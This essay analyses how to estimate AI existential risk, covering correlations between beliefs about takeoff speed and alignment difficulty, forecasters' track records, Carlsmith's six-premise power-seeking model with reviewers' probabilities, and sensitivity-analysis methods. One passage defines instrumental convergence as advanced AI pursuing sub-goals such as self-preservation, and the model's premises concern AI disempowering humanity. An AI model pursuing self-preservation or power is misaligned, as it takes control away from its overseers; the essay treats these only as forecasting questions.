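People who worry most about AI tend to expect both rapid change and hard alignment, so a pessimist's bundle would naturally include both. An online exchange from September 2025 gives a reason to think that rapid change may instead go with easier alignment. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) had defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated whether AI systems just good enough to replace human researchers could do enough alignment work before far more capable systems arrived. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that the estimate left out a correlation.

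Lifland's argument starts from the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress an extra unit of thinking produces. Suppose these returns are low because, for example, theory and small experiments are poor guides to how large systems behave. AI researchers will then improve AI only slowly, so takeoff will be slow. Alignment researchers will face the same obstacle, so alignment will take more work. Slower takeoff therefore goes with harder alignment.

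Greenblatt mostly agreed and acknowledged that his analysis had ignored the link. He also gave a reason for the opposite correlation. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that researchers could discover largely from first principles, and he thought alignment would be harder if so. Takeoff would presumably be fast too, because a single discovery could suddenly make AI much more capable. Lifland called these good points, and the exchange ended without either of them estimating the size of the correlation. Low returns to research seem more relevant if AI keeps improving through large training runs and many experiments.

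The sign of the correlation greatly affects the chance of success. In a simple model, slow takeoff allows four units of alignment work before dangerous systems arrive, and fast takeoff allows one. Slow and fast takeoff each have a 50% chance, and so do hard and easy alignment.

| How takeoff and alignment go together | Chance of success if hard alignment needs 2 units and easy needs ½ | Chance of success if hard alignment needs 8 units and easy needs 2 |
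|---|---|---|
| No link | 75% | 25% |
| Slow with hard, fast with easy | 100% | 0% |
| Fast with hard, slow with easy | 50% | 50% |

The middle row illustrates Lifland's claim that including his correlation should push a probability towards the extremes. Good news about one quantity always comes with bad news about the other, so nearly all possible worlds are moderately difficult. If moderate difficulty is manageable, success becomes very likely; otherwise, failure does. An analyst who copied the pessimist's and optimist's bundles from real people would use the bottom row.

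A person can accept Lifland's link and still have good reason to raise her estimate of alignment difficulty when takeoff turns out to be fast. Suppose a pessimist gives 80% to fast takeoff and 80% to hard alignment, and an optimist gives 20% to each. Both accept Lifland's argument, so they put the chance of fast takeoff and hard alignment together three percentage points below the product of their two estimates, at 61% for the pessimist and 1% for the optimist. If takeoff is fast, the pessimist should lower her estimate for hard alignment from 80% to about 76%, and the optimist should lower his from 20% to 5%. But someone who trusted them equally should raise hers from 50% to 62%, because fast takeoff also makes the pessimist more credible. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the formula, the first term is −0.03 and the second is +0.09.

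Greenblatt also mentioned the correlation among people. He wrote that people who think alignment is harder tend to expect a slower takeoff, but he listed this among his reasons against Lifland's link, where "faster" would make more sense than "slower". The contrast between Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups also suggests that people who think alignment is harder tend to expect a faster takeoff.

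### Other reasons for beliefs to cluster

Beliefs can also cluster because people influence one another. Field notes that online debate about existential risk from AI has begun to turn tribal, and comments on Raemon's post give some examples. Drake Thomas wrote that he tells people who are very worried about AI that things have some chance of turning out all right, and stresses the danger to enthusiasts. He mentions the points he shares with each audience partly so that they won't think he belongs to the opposing tribe. Raemon had asked readers not to distance themselves from the book over unimportant disagreements. Vladimir Nesov answered that he could support a cause while disputing claims attached to it, and that small disagreements add up. If most people instead keep quiet about disagreements with their own side, their stated beliefs will cluster even where no argument connects them.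 One comment thread can't show how common this is.

Shared reading could produce a similar pattern. Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. People who know the term have probably read some of the same few authors, and may have also picked up those authors' views on takeoff and governments. If so, agreement between two such readers on all three subjects is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

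Some people may be optimists, or may give any disaster a low probability. Small habits like this matter in a model that multiplies probabilities. If someone halves or doubles every probability in a six-step model, the final estimate will be 64 times too low or too high.

Trust in long theoretical arguments is a less clear case. The concerned group in the 2023 project gave such arguments more weight than the sceptics did. That attitude would lead a person to accept a long argument for hard alignment and another for fast takeoff, though neither conclusion supports the other. But long arguments about AI may be more reliable than sceptics think, and if one proved correct, the others would deserve somewhat more trust.

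An analyst should keep a correlation if it reflects a link between the facts and remove it if it reflects a shared error. One test is whether the two beliefs would still go together if every forecaster reasoned perfectly from all the evidence. The correlation would remain if both estimates depend on warning shots, but it would disappear if both depend on the forecaster's temperament. If it comes from how much forecasters trust long arguments, the result depends on how good those arguments are, which the forecasters already disagree about.

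Removing a correlation doesn't remove the error behind it. An analyst can remove the correlation by pairing one person's answer about alignment with someone else's answer about governments. But if half the sample habitually gives numbers twice as high as they should be, the average for each question will still be too high after the shuffle. The analyst would have to correct the numbers themselves, which requires knowing who was wrong.

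### Does one correct forecast support the rest of a bundle?

In the example with two forecasters, a single piece of news raised trust in the pessimist from 50% to 80%, on alignment as well as on states. That result depended on having only two sets of views to choose from. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist each get 35% of the trust, and the other 30% is split equally between two people with mixed views. One gives 80% to "alignment fails" and 20% to "states fail", and the other does the reverse. News that states have failed then raises the probability that alignment fails from 50% to only 57%, compared with 68% in the two-forecaster example. One correct forecast is weaker evidence for a person's other forecasts when mixed views are more common.

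Resolved forecasts about AI progress from the 2022 tournament favour the domain experts, who were the more worried group. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and its superforecasters 2.3%. On that result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put about 79% of her trust in the experts. On three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual scores 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

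Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this counts much the same evidence four times. All four results depended on how fast AI systems improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have forecast all four badly. The evidence also supports only a belief about the pace of AI. A person who expected rapid progress and easy alignment could have made the same forecasts as one who expected rapid progress and catastrophe.

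The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Perhaps the experts expected technology in general to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, though the experts on the two subjects may have been different people.

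Across all 38 resolved questions, short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so the result supports neither the optimists nor the pessimists over the other. The test is also weak. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. People with opposite views of the next century could do about equally well on such questions.

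A survey with harder questions about AI gave a similar result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed 421 people's forecasts of what would happen by the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, and chance could easily explain the later group's slight lead (p = 0.39). This analysis compared views on timing, not risk, and the survey included few real optimists, since three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

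This group judged AI progress well, but roughly speaking it underestimated the potential for misuse and overestimated public alarm, which could affect how governments respond. Its median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. An analyst who trusted all the group's beliefs more because it was right about FrontierMath would have made her other forecasts worse.

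Benchmark forecasts may also fail to separate worldviews because people disagree about what a benchmark means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think progress on benchmarks indicates progress towards AGI. Both could predict next year's scores correctly, and neither would have a reason to change his date.

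Long-run risks are especially hard to test this way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such stand-ins by having the two sides look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would most change their estimates for 2100. Answers to these questions are a better basis for updating than overall accuracy, because each participant has to say in advance how an answer bears on the risk.

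The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of AI experts and superforecasters could provide a more direct test. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes a round in which the same people forecast both the arrival of AGI and near-term progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Once the near-term questions resolve, anyone with the individual answers could check whether the more accurate people held different views about the long run. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) mentions identifying the most accurate forecasters and looking at their other beliefs, but only as something the institute is excited to do.

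One question from the 2022 tournament should separate the groups more clearly: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does, someone who had trusted the groups equally should put 90% of her trust in the experts' view of when AGI arrives. She would still need separate evidence about whether companies can align AGI and whether governments can cope with it.

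## How does changing one estimate at a time mislead?

Once a person has worked out which of her beliefs are really linked, she still has to calculate what they imply about the size of a risk. Changing one estimate at a time can mislead her in four ways. It leaves most combinations of values untested, doesn't show how parameters amplify one another, tests combinations that nobody believes, and leaves out the covariance between estimates. All four problems appear when we apply the method to numbers that people gave for Carlsmith's model.

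### Ten sets of values for one model

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the reviews and links to a public table of the reviewers' probabilities for his six premises. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a single probability for each premise. Among those not yet introduced, Garfinkel works on AI governance, Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad are philosophers, and Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team.

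| | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Costly failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
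| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Average | 62% | 69% | 51% | 58% | 52% | 85% | 10.6% |

The six probabilities in each row are the reviewer's published values. The products, the averages and all the figures derived from them below were calculated from those values for this report.

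One funder chose the ten people in the table, so they are not a representative sample. The table also leaves out Soares, Wallace and the second anonymous reviewer, who did not give a usable number for every premise. Their overall estimates were above 77%, 2% and below 0.001% respectively, so the table lacks one of the most worried reviewers and one of the least worried. Still, it gives full sets of estimates from identifiable people, which the surveys in the earlier sections mostly do not.

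### Most combinations go untested

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and called it "possibly definitive". If a model has three parameters, their ranges can be drawn as the edges of a cube with sides of length 1, with the baseline at the centre. Moving one parameter to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre. The six points reached this way all lie on the sphere that just fits inside the cube. The corners, where all three parameters are extreme together, lie outside the sphere.

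The sphere fills about 52% of the cube, which doesn't sound too bad. But the share falls quickly as parameters are added. With n parameters it is

π^(n/2) / (Γ(n/2 + 1) × 2ⁿ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For six parameters, as in Carlsmith's model, the share is about 8%. For ten it is 0.25%, hence the claim that a one-at-a-time analysis of ten parameters leaves 99.75% of the space unexplored. As Saltelli and colleagues point out, even this is generous, because the method doesn't explore the inside of the sphere either. It only moves along the lines that run from the centre to the faces.

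This geometric argument proves that the analyst hasn't looked at the corners of the cube, but someone has to show separately that a corner matters. It counts every combination equally, even though a funder has no reason to care about a corner whose values could never occur together. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a short article for general readers, gives Saltelli's remedy, which is to spread the test points as evenly as possible over all combinations. For the reviewers' table, this would mean pairing Thorstad's 0.1% for hard alignment with Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment.

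In Carlsmith's model, one corner does matter because two reviewers' estimates are close to it. The table below starts from Carlsmith's 5.1% and changes one premise at a time to the lowest and highest values anyone in the group gave.

| Premise moved | Total at the lowest value | Total at the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 0.01% | 10.3% |
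| 4. Costly failures | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.06% | 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 2.7% | 5.3% |

A director who saw only this table would underestimate how much the reviewers' disagreements could change the risk. The highest figure here is 12.2%, but Lifland's values give 30% and Kokotajlo's give 43.5%. The risk in Thorstad's row is several hundred times lower than the lowest figure here.

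Saltelli and colleagues suggest that this narrowness is part of the method's appeal. Modellers tend to be comfortable with their baseline and reluctant to move far from it. Letting all the inputs vary may also produce a range too wide for the client to welcome. The reviewers' products, for example, run from practically zero to 43.5%, a range that is hard to present in a grant memo.

### Interactions disappear

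Two parameters interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. UABDivulga describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of its inputs. Someone who varies one input at a time will never see the explosion. Similarly, an AI system that can design a pathogen may do little harm if only a few vetted people can use it, as may open access to AI if no system has that ability.

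Replacing Carlsmith's values with Kokotajlo's one at a time, and changing each one back before moving the next, adds these amounts to the 5.1% total:

0.9 + 0.6 + 4.5 + 2.0 + 7.1 + 0.2 ≈ 15.3 percentage points

That suggests a total of about 20%. But Kokotajlo's values give 43.5%, so about 23 points of the 38-point gap between the two men's estimates come from interactions between premises. For instance, raising premise 3 to Kokotajlo's 75% adds 4.5 points if premise 5 is at Carlsmith's 40%, and 10.7 points if it is at 95%.

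In Carlsmith's model, an analyst can easily avoid this problem by reporting multipliers instead of percentage points. The model only multiplies, so raising premise 5 from 40% to 95% multiplies the total by 2.375 whatever the other values are, and the multipliers for several changes can be combined without error. Kokotajlo's six multipliers have a product of about 8.5, which raises the total from 5.1% to 43.5%. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the premises interact strongly when changes are measured in percentage points but not when they are measured in logarithms.

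This stops working once a model contains more than one route to disaster. Suppose the total risk is the risk from misalignment plus the risk from power concentration, and harder alignment raises the first and lowers the second. The factor by which harder alignment multiplies the total then depends on the initial size of each risk, so taking logarithms doesn't help. A funder comparing several AI risks needs a model of this kind.

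### Nobody holds the combinations it tests

No reviewer holds any of the twelve sets of values in the one-at-a-time table. Aschenbrenner, the reviewer closest to Carlsmith, gives the same estimates as he does for premises 2, 3 and 4 but differs on the other three. Four of the nine reviewers differ from Carlsmith on all six premises.

Changing one estimate at a time shows how the model's total responds to that estimate. The results mislead if a reader takes the 10.3% for premise 3 as what a person who thinks alignment is very hard should believe. Four reviewers put premise 3 at 70% or higher, and their totals are 43.5%, 30%, 9% and 2.3%. Nanda's 9% is close to the one-at-a-time result, but mostly by coincidence, because he also gave 50% for incentives, where Carlsmith gave 80%, and a much higher value than Carlsmith's for disempowerment.

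An analyst who rejects combinations of estimates because they look odd risks discarding coherent views. The reviewer Anonymous 1, for example, gave the highest value of anyone for hard alignment and the second highest for disempowerment, but only 10% for costly failures. Someone who expects beliefs to run from optimistic to pessimistic might throw that row out as a mistake, but it makes sense. Anonymous 1 expected warning shots and feedback to prevent most serious failures. The 90% for disempowerment applies only if failures happen anyway, when the usual safeguards would already have broken down and it would be reasonable to expect the worst.

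So the choice of which combinations to test has to be based on the reviewers' actual answers, which also contain the information that the one-at-a-time method leaves out.

### The covariance drops out

For any two uncertain quantities,

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Across the ten rows, the reviewers' values average 51% for premise 3 and 52% for premise 5, and multiplying these averages gives 26.5%. Multiplying each reviewer's own two values first and then averaging the products gives 33.4%. The difference of 6.9 percentage points is the covariance between the two sets of values.

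The correlation coefficient for this pair is 0.91, or 0.87 without Thorstad, whose two tiny values would strengthen any correlation. People who thought alignment was harder also thought it more likely that failures would grow until humanity lost control. The correlation is far higher than any in Field's survey of AI researchers. But with only nine people, the usual margin of error for 0.87 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. This is also the strongest of the 15 pairs, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Twelve of the 15 correlations are positive, but most of them are much weaker.

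With six factors the formula has many more terms, but the comparison works the same way. Multiplying the six column averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each person's six estimates and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6%, nearly twice as much. Someone who trusts all ten people equally should use 10.6%, because her probability for the catastrophe is the average of theirs.

Without Thorstad, the product of the averages is 7.5% and the average of the products is 11.8%, so he accounts for some of the gap between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a much larger effect. Their products make up about 70% of the sum of the ten products, and without them the figures are 3.0% and 4.0%. The average of the products is higher in every version, but the gap is large only if Kokotajlo and Lifland are included.

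One-at-a-time analysis can't capture the covariance, which only has an effect when two parameters change together. An analyst who uses averages as her baseline starts from 5.6% and draws every bar of her tornado plot around that figure. Even if each bar is accurate, the centre will be too low for anyone who takes all ten reviewers seriously.

### Mixing different people's answers

A larger survey produced almost the same gap. Froolow, a forum writer with a background in health economics, reported it in a 2022 essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. He surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of forums where AI risk is often discussed, with questions based on Carlsmith's premises. His questions had no 2070 deadline, assumed that AGI would be invented, and covered only AI that is out of human control.

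Froolow borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. For each premise he picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single run might combine Alice's view of incentives with Bob's view of alignment and Carol's view of disempowerment. He multiplied the answers, repeated this 5,000 times and studied the spread of the results. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. About half of the runs therefore came out below 3%.

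Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean of odds, and much of the discussion was about whether that was the right kind of average. The simple average of the runs was 9.6%. A commenter suggested comparing this with the result of multiplying each respondent's own answers together. Froolow did so and got an average of 17.3%.

Another commenter noticed that Froolow didn't need the 5,000 runs to get the simple average. With enough random mixing, that average must approach the product of the average answers to each question, which Froolow then calculated as 9.7%. So his 9.6% and 17.3% correspond to the 5.6% and 10.6% from Carlsmith's reviewers. The second figure is 1.8 times the first for Froolow and 1.9 times the first for Carlsmith's reviewers. Part of Froolow's gap may come from unanswered questions, which the two calculations treat differently.

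Froolow acknowledged this problem in his essay, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI turns out to be a copy of a human brain, AGI's arrival and easy alignment could be correlated. He nevertheless defended treating the answers as independent. He found more correlations between his questions than chance would produce, but thought most of them were confined to the part of the model about alignment. He had also tried a shorter model that merged some closely related steps, and low-risk results were still common. He knew of no strong theoretical case that particular premises were linked. He also argued that an error of about 50% was tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten.

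One critic replied that Froolow had measured the correlations on the wrong scale. In a model that multiplies probabilities, the difference between 1% and 10% matters as much as the difference between 10% and 100%, but it has little effect on an ordinary correlation coefficient, so the critic wanted correlations between logarithms. He also suspected that a few optimists had given many of the very low answers. Froolow pointed out that the critic had looked at the table of Carlsmith's reviewers, not the survey. In the survey, he said, five people had given exactly one answer below 10%, two had given two such answers, two had given three and one had given four.

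Those counts support the critic. They add up to 19 low answers out of about 252. If the low answers had been spread randomly across respondents, about 0.3 respondents would be expected to have three or more, but three did. Froolow accepted that this looked like some correlation, though not enough to overturn his conclusion about low-risk worlds.

Modest correlations between premises can also add up to a large error. Suppose there are six premises, each with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 30 points, and every pair has a correlation of only 0.2. Each of the 15 pairs then raises the average product by about 5%, and together they raise it by about 75%, before counting the smaller terms that involve three or more premises. The average product can therefore be nearly double what it would be if the premises were independent.

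Froolow's claim that nobody had made a theoretical case for links is too strong, since Kokotajlo's review had already made one based on warning shots. But he has a point about the size of the error, because 9.6% and 17.3% lead to the same answer if the question is whether AI deserves any money at all. The difference matters more to a funder that already has a number in mind. The Future Fund's central estimate was 15%, and the survey's result is well below that if the answers are mixed and slightly above it if they are kept together.

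### When does multiplying need independence?

People sometimes object that Carlsmith had no right to multiply his six probabilities because the premises are obviously related. This is a misunderstanding. The rule he used is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying conditional probabilities works for any events, however strongly they are linked, because the conditional probabilities already account for the links. Suppose half the boxes of light bulbs in a shop contain only working bulbs and the other half only dead ones. The chance that the first ten bulbs from a box chosen at random all work is 50%, because the first bulb has a 50% chance of working and each later bulb has a 100% chance if the earlier ones worked. Using 50% for all ten bulbs would give about 0.1%, which is wrong because 50% is the wrong probability for the later bulbs.

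Multiplying estimates from different people gives a fair summary of the group only if people's answers to one question are independent of their answers to the others. Lifland's 80% for disempowerment is his estimate for a world in which the first four premises have come true as he imagines them. Combining it with Garfinkel's 15% for hard alignment gives a product that neither of them would accept. Multiplying column averages also requires independence.

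Holding the other premises fixed requires a slightly weaker condition, which is that the reason for changing one estimate has no bearing on the others. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 already assumes that premise 3 is true. If he learned only that premise 3 was more likely than he had thought, and not why, he could leave the 65% alone and the one-at-a-time result would be right. But people usually change their minds for a reason, and for the critic in the first section, the reason for raising premise 3 was also a reason for raising premises 4 and 5.

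### The multiple-stage fallacy

A different objection applies to anyone who splits a forecast into many steps, including people who never mix answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Bentham's Bulldog*, a philosophy blog, provided a recent example in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods succeed if it doesn't, a 60% chance that people shut dangerous systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Every one of these escapes has to fail for a catastrophe to happen:

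0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher, sets out Yudkowsky's three reasons for distrusting an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones happened. They forget other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will give any ten-step argument a probability of 11% or less.

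The blogger had anticipated this. He wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier escapes having failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. The reply objected that saying he was conditioning doesn't guarantee that he did. It cited a passage where he took "the outside view on each step", meaning a general presumption of uncertainty, which is hard to combine with imagining one specific and already alarming world. It also listed routes that his five steps leave out, such as misuse and a gradual loss of human influence, although he had given misuse a separate 8%.

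The reply also gives an example where multiplying favours pessimists instead of optimists. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years because that number feels reasonable. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, so the chance of disaster is 63%. In his review of Carlsmith, Soares similarly thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Whoever chooses the steps can push the answer in either direction, probably without meaning to.

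Carlsmith took the worry seriously but didn't think the solution was to stop splitting claims up, since a single overall number can hide how many things have to happen. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and again as a case for the opposite conclusion. He could think of some missing routes, such as people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, but doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. Missing half of the risk would still mean a large correction to an estimate of 5%.

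The reviewers' overall estimates are a partial check. Nine of the ten are within a percentage point of the product of that reviewer's six values, but this is limited reassurance because those nine may simply have multiplied. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, gave 65% overall, although his values multiply to 43.5%. When Good Judgment later surveyed 21 superforecasters, it added a question about the fallacy. The gap between their overall figure and the product of their group values isn't clear evidence of the fallacy, because disagreement among the forecasters could also produce a gap.

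Failing to update far enough is closely connected with the missing covariance. A reader might trust the ten people in the table equally, in which case her initial estimate for premise 5 might be their average, 52%. If premises 1 to 4 all come true, her trust should shift towards the people who expected this, as in the earlier example with two forecasters. Kokotajlo's share of her trust should rise from 10% to 29%, and Garfinkel's should fall to about 1%. The table gives her estimate for each premise with and without this correction.

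| Premise | Average with equal trust throughout | Average after the earlier premises come true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Incentives | 69% | 66% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 51% | 59% |
| 4. Costly failures | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 52% | 71% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 85% | 94% |
| All six | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The right-hand column multiplies to exactly the average of the ten products. A reader who fills in the left-hand column makes the first of Yudkowsky's three mistakes. She multiplies correctly, but her result is off by the covariance she left out. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust many sets of conditional probabilities, especially averages, but it doesn't show that a careful person's product is too low.

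### When is the one-at-a-time test sound?

Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proven to be linear, in which each parameter's contribution doesn't depend on the others. An analyst can then work out the result at any unexplored corner of the cube by adding up the separate changes. Covariance doesn't affect the average either, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the quantities are correlated. But the analyst still has to know which changes to add. If a pessimist's view raises two parameters and each adds 5 points, a reader can't tell from two separate 5-point bars on a chart that her view implies an increase of 10.

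Interactions between premises also matter little when the changes are small. Raising two of Carlsmith's premises by a tenth each increases the total by 21%, close to the 20% found by adding their separate effects. Doubling both increases it by 300%, but the separate effects add up to only 200%. Correlation can still mislead when the changes are small. If premise 5 rises by a tenth whenever premise 3 does, changing premise 3 alone gives an increase of 10% when the true increase is 21%.

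If two parameters are unrelated, both among people and in the world, then changing one while holding the other fixed describes a position someone could well hold, and it ignores no covariance. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the values for hard alignment are almost uncorrelated (r is about 0.1) with the values for premise 6, which concerns how bad it would be if humanity lost control. Changing one of these while holding the other fixed seems reasonable, at least based on ten people's answers.

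The method also suits a grant that would change only one premise. If a research project would reduce the probability of premise 3 by a tenth and affect nothing else, the other five values should stay fixed, however the estimates correlate across forecasters. The result still depends on whose estimates are used. The project would remove about 0.5 percentage points of risk with Carlsmith's estimates and about 4.4 with Kokotajlo's.

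## Which methods handle correlated estimates?

Most grants and most changes of mind affect several estimates at once, so an analyst usually needs a method that lets other estimates change when one does. She still has to tell a funder which parameter matters, which is why changing one estimate at a time was attractive. Health economists have the same problem when they judge whether a treatment is worth its price, because the inputs to their models are often correlated. They have developed several methods that AI risk analysts could borrow.

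### Fix one estimate and let the others follow

Conditional one-way analysis sets one parameter to a chosen value, then gives the other parameters the values one would expect alongside it. The result is E[Y | X = x], the expected output Y when the parameter X equals x. Calculating it requires a joint distribution (the probabilities of all combinations of parameter values) or at least a sample of combinations.

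*Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis with Multiple Comparators* (McCabe, Tramonti and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps for comparing medical treatments. The analyst picks a parameter and chooses about 100 values for it, with 1% of the probability between each value and the next. She fixes the parameter at each value in turn, runs the model many times with random draws for all the other inputs, and averages the results for each treatment. This produces a curve for each treatment, showing how its average result changes with the parameter.

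Their example compares five tests that spare some breast cancer patients chemotherapy with the older practice of giving it to everyone. The price of one test, Oncotype DX, ranges from $270 to $7,593. Oncotype DX is the best value until its price nears the 60th percentile of that range, where another test overtakes it, so there is about a 60% chance that its price is low enough for it to come first. A funder could draw the same chart with a curve for each grant and alignment difficulty on the horizontal axis. Where the top two curves cross, there would be a rank reversal, meaning a different grant comes first.

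After fixing one input, the analyst has to draw the others from their distributions given that value. Using the same distributions at every value would ignore the correlation. McCabe and colleagues say their approach respects correlations, but they don't include this requirement in their list of steps.

Gal and Benedict (2021), in *A Computationally Efficient Alternative Method for Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that testing 100 parameters at 10 values each, with 1,000 draws per value, takes a million runs. They propose running one large simulation, grouping the draws by the value of the parameter of interest, and averaging the output within each group, which takes 1% of the runs. If the simulation draws its inputs jointly, each group automatically keeps their correlation, so it is harder to leave out by mistake.

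The same sorting works on the answers of ten forecasters, Carlsmith and his reviewers, with each person as one draw. The table below splits them into the five who gave the lowest values for a premise and the five who gave the highest. It leaves out premises 1, 2 and 5, where ties in the middle prevent an even split.

| Premise | Average value in each half | Total if only this premise moves from the group average | Average of the reviewers' own totals |
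|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment hard | 29% and 73% | 3.2% and 8.0% | 1.9% and 19.2% |
| 4. Costly failures | 39% and 78% | 3.7% and 7.5% | 3.0% and 18.1% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 73% and 97% | 4.8% and 6.4% | 3.6% and 17.5% |

If all we know about a reviewer is that he thinks alignment is hard, we should expect his total to be about 19%, not 8%. But this method can mislead. In the last row, the right-hand column makes premise 6 look almost as important as alignment difficulty, even though premise 6 hardly affects the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland have by far the highest totals, and both are in the upper half for all three premises, so the figure for each premise also reflects their other beliefs. The 17.5% therefore doesn't justify paying philosophers to settle premise 6. An analyst should show both columns, because the middle one gives the effect of the premise alone.

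Putting the average values for each half into the model saves work but can give the wrong result. For the people who think alignment is hard, it gives 17.1% instead of 19.2%, because their other estimates are still correlated with one another.

Conditional analysis isn't always worth the effort. *The Application and Implications of Novel Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2020) compared three improved one-way methods and found that only the fully probabilistic one includes correlation, but that a simpler one can be enough for some models.

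### Draw all the estimates together

Ten reviewers are a very small sample, so an analyst may prefer to generate thousands of combinations. She first gives each parameter its own distribution, for example by asking forecasters for low, middle and high values. She also needs a rank correlation for every pair of parameters, which is calculated from each value's position in order from lowest to highest. Taking logarithms doesn't change these positions, so rank correlation avoids the dispute over which scale Froolow should have used. For hard alignment and disempowerment, the reviewers' rank correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary coefficient.

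A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. With the widely used Gaussian copula, the steps for two parameters are:

1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and e, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Calculate z₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)e, which has a correlation of ρ with z₁.
3. Convert z₁ and z₂ to percentiles of the bell curve. For example, 1.28 is the 90th percentile.
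4. Give each parameter the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

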